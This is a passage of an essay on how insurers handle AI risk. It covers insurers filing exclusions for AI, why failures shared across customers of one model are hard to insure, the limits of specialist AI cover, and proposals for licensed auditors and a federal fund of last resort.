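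Most insurers have so far moved toward not covering AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described growing interest in three standard exclusions. Insurers may not use the exclusions they are allowed, though, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

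Insurers' two main difficulties are that they can't see how their customers use AI and that they fear failures that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it pays out about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If all the customers depend on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers would want to hold $1 billion in reserve to earn $10 million in premiums. Insurance therefore works worst for shared failures, which are the kind Christiano's argument depends on.

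Some specialist insurers do sell cover and examine what they insure. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. But specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly had cover of only up to $300 million. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

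Even a large insurance market might not find many faults. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. An insurer also gains nothing by finding a failure that would never lead to a claim.

Exclusions could still make companies more careful, because uninsured companies bear their own losses. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to well-tested systems and reckless ones. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that insurers make good risk management a condition of full cover. For that to work, someone has to check that customers do what they promise, and CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations for the job. It also proposes a federal fund of last resort for catastrophic losses,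 like the one for American nuclear plants. Such a fund would help pay victims, but it would give nobody a reason to look for faults unless access depended on passing those checks.
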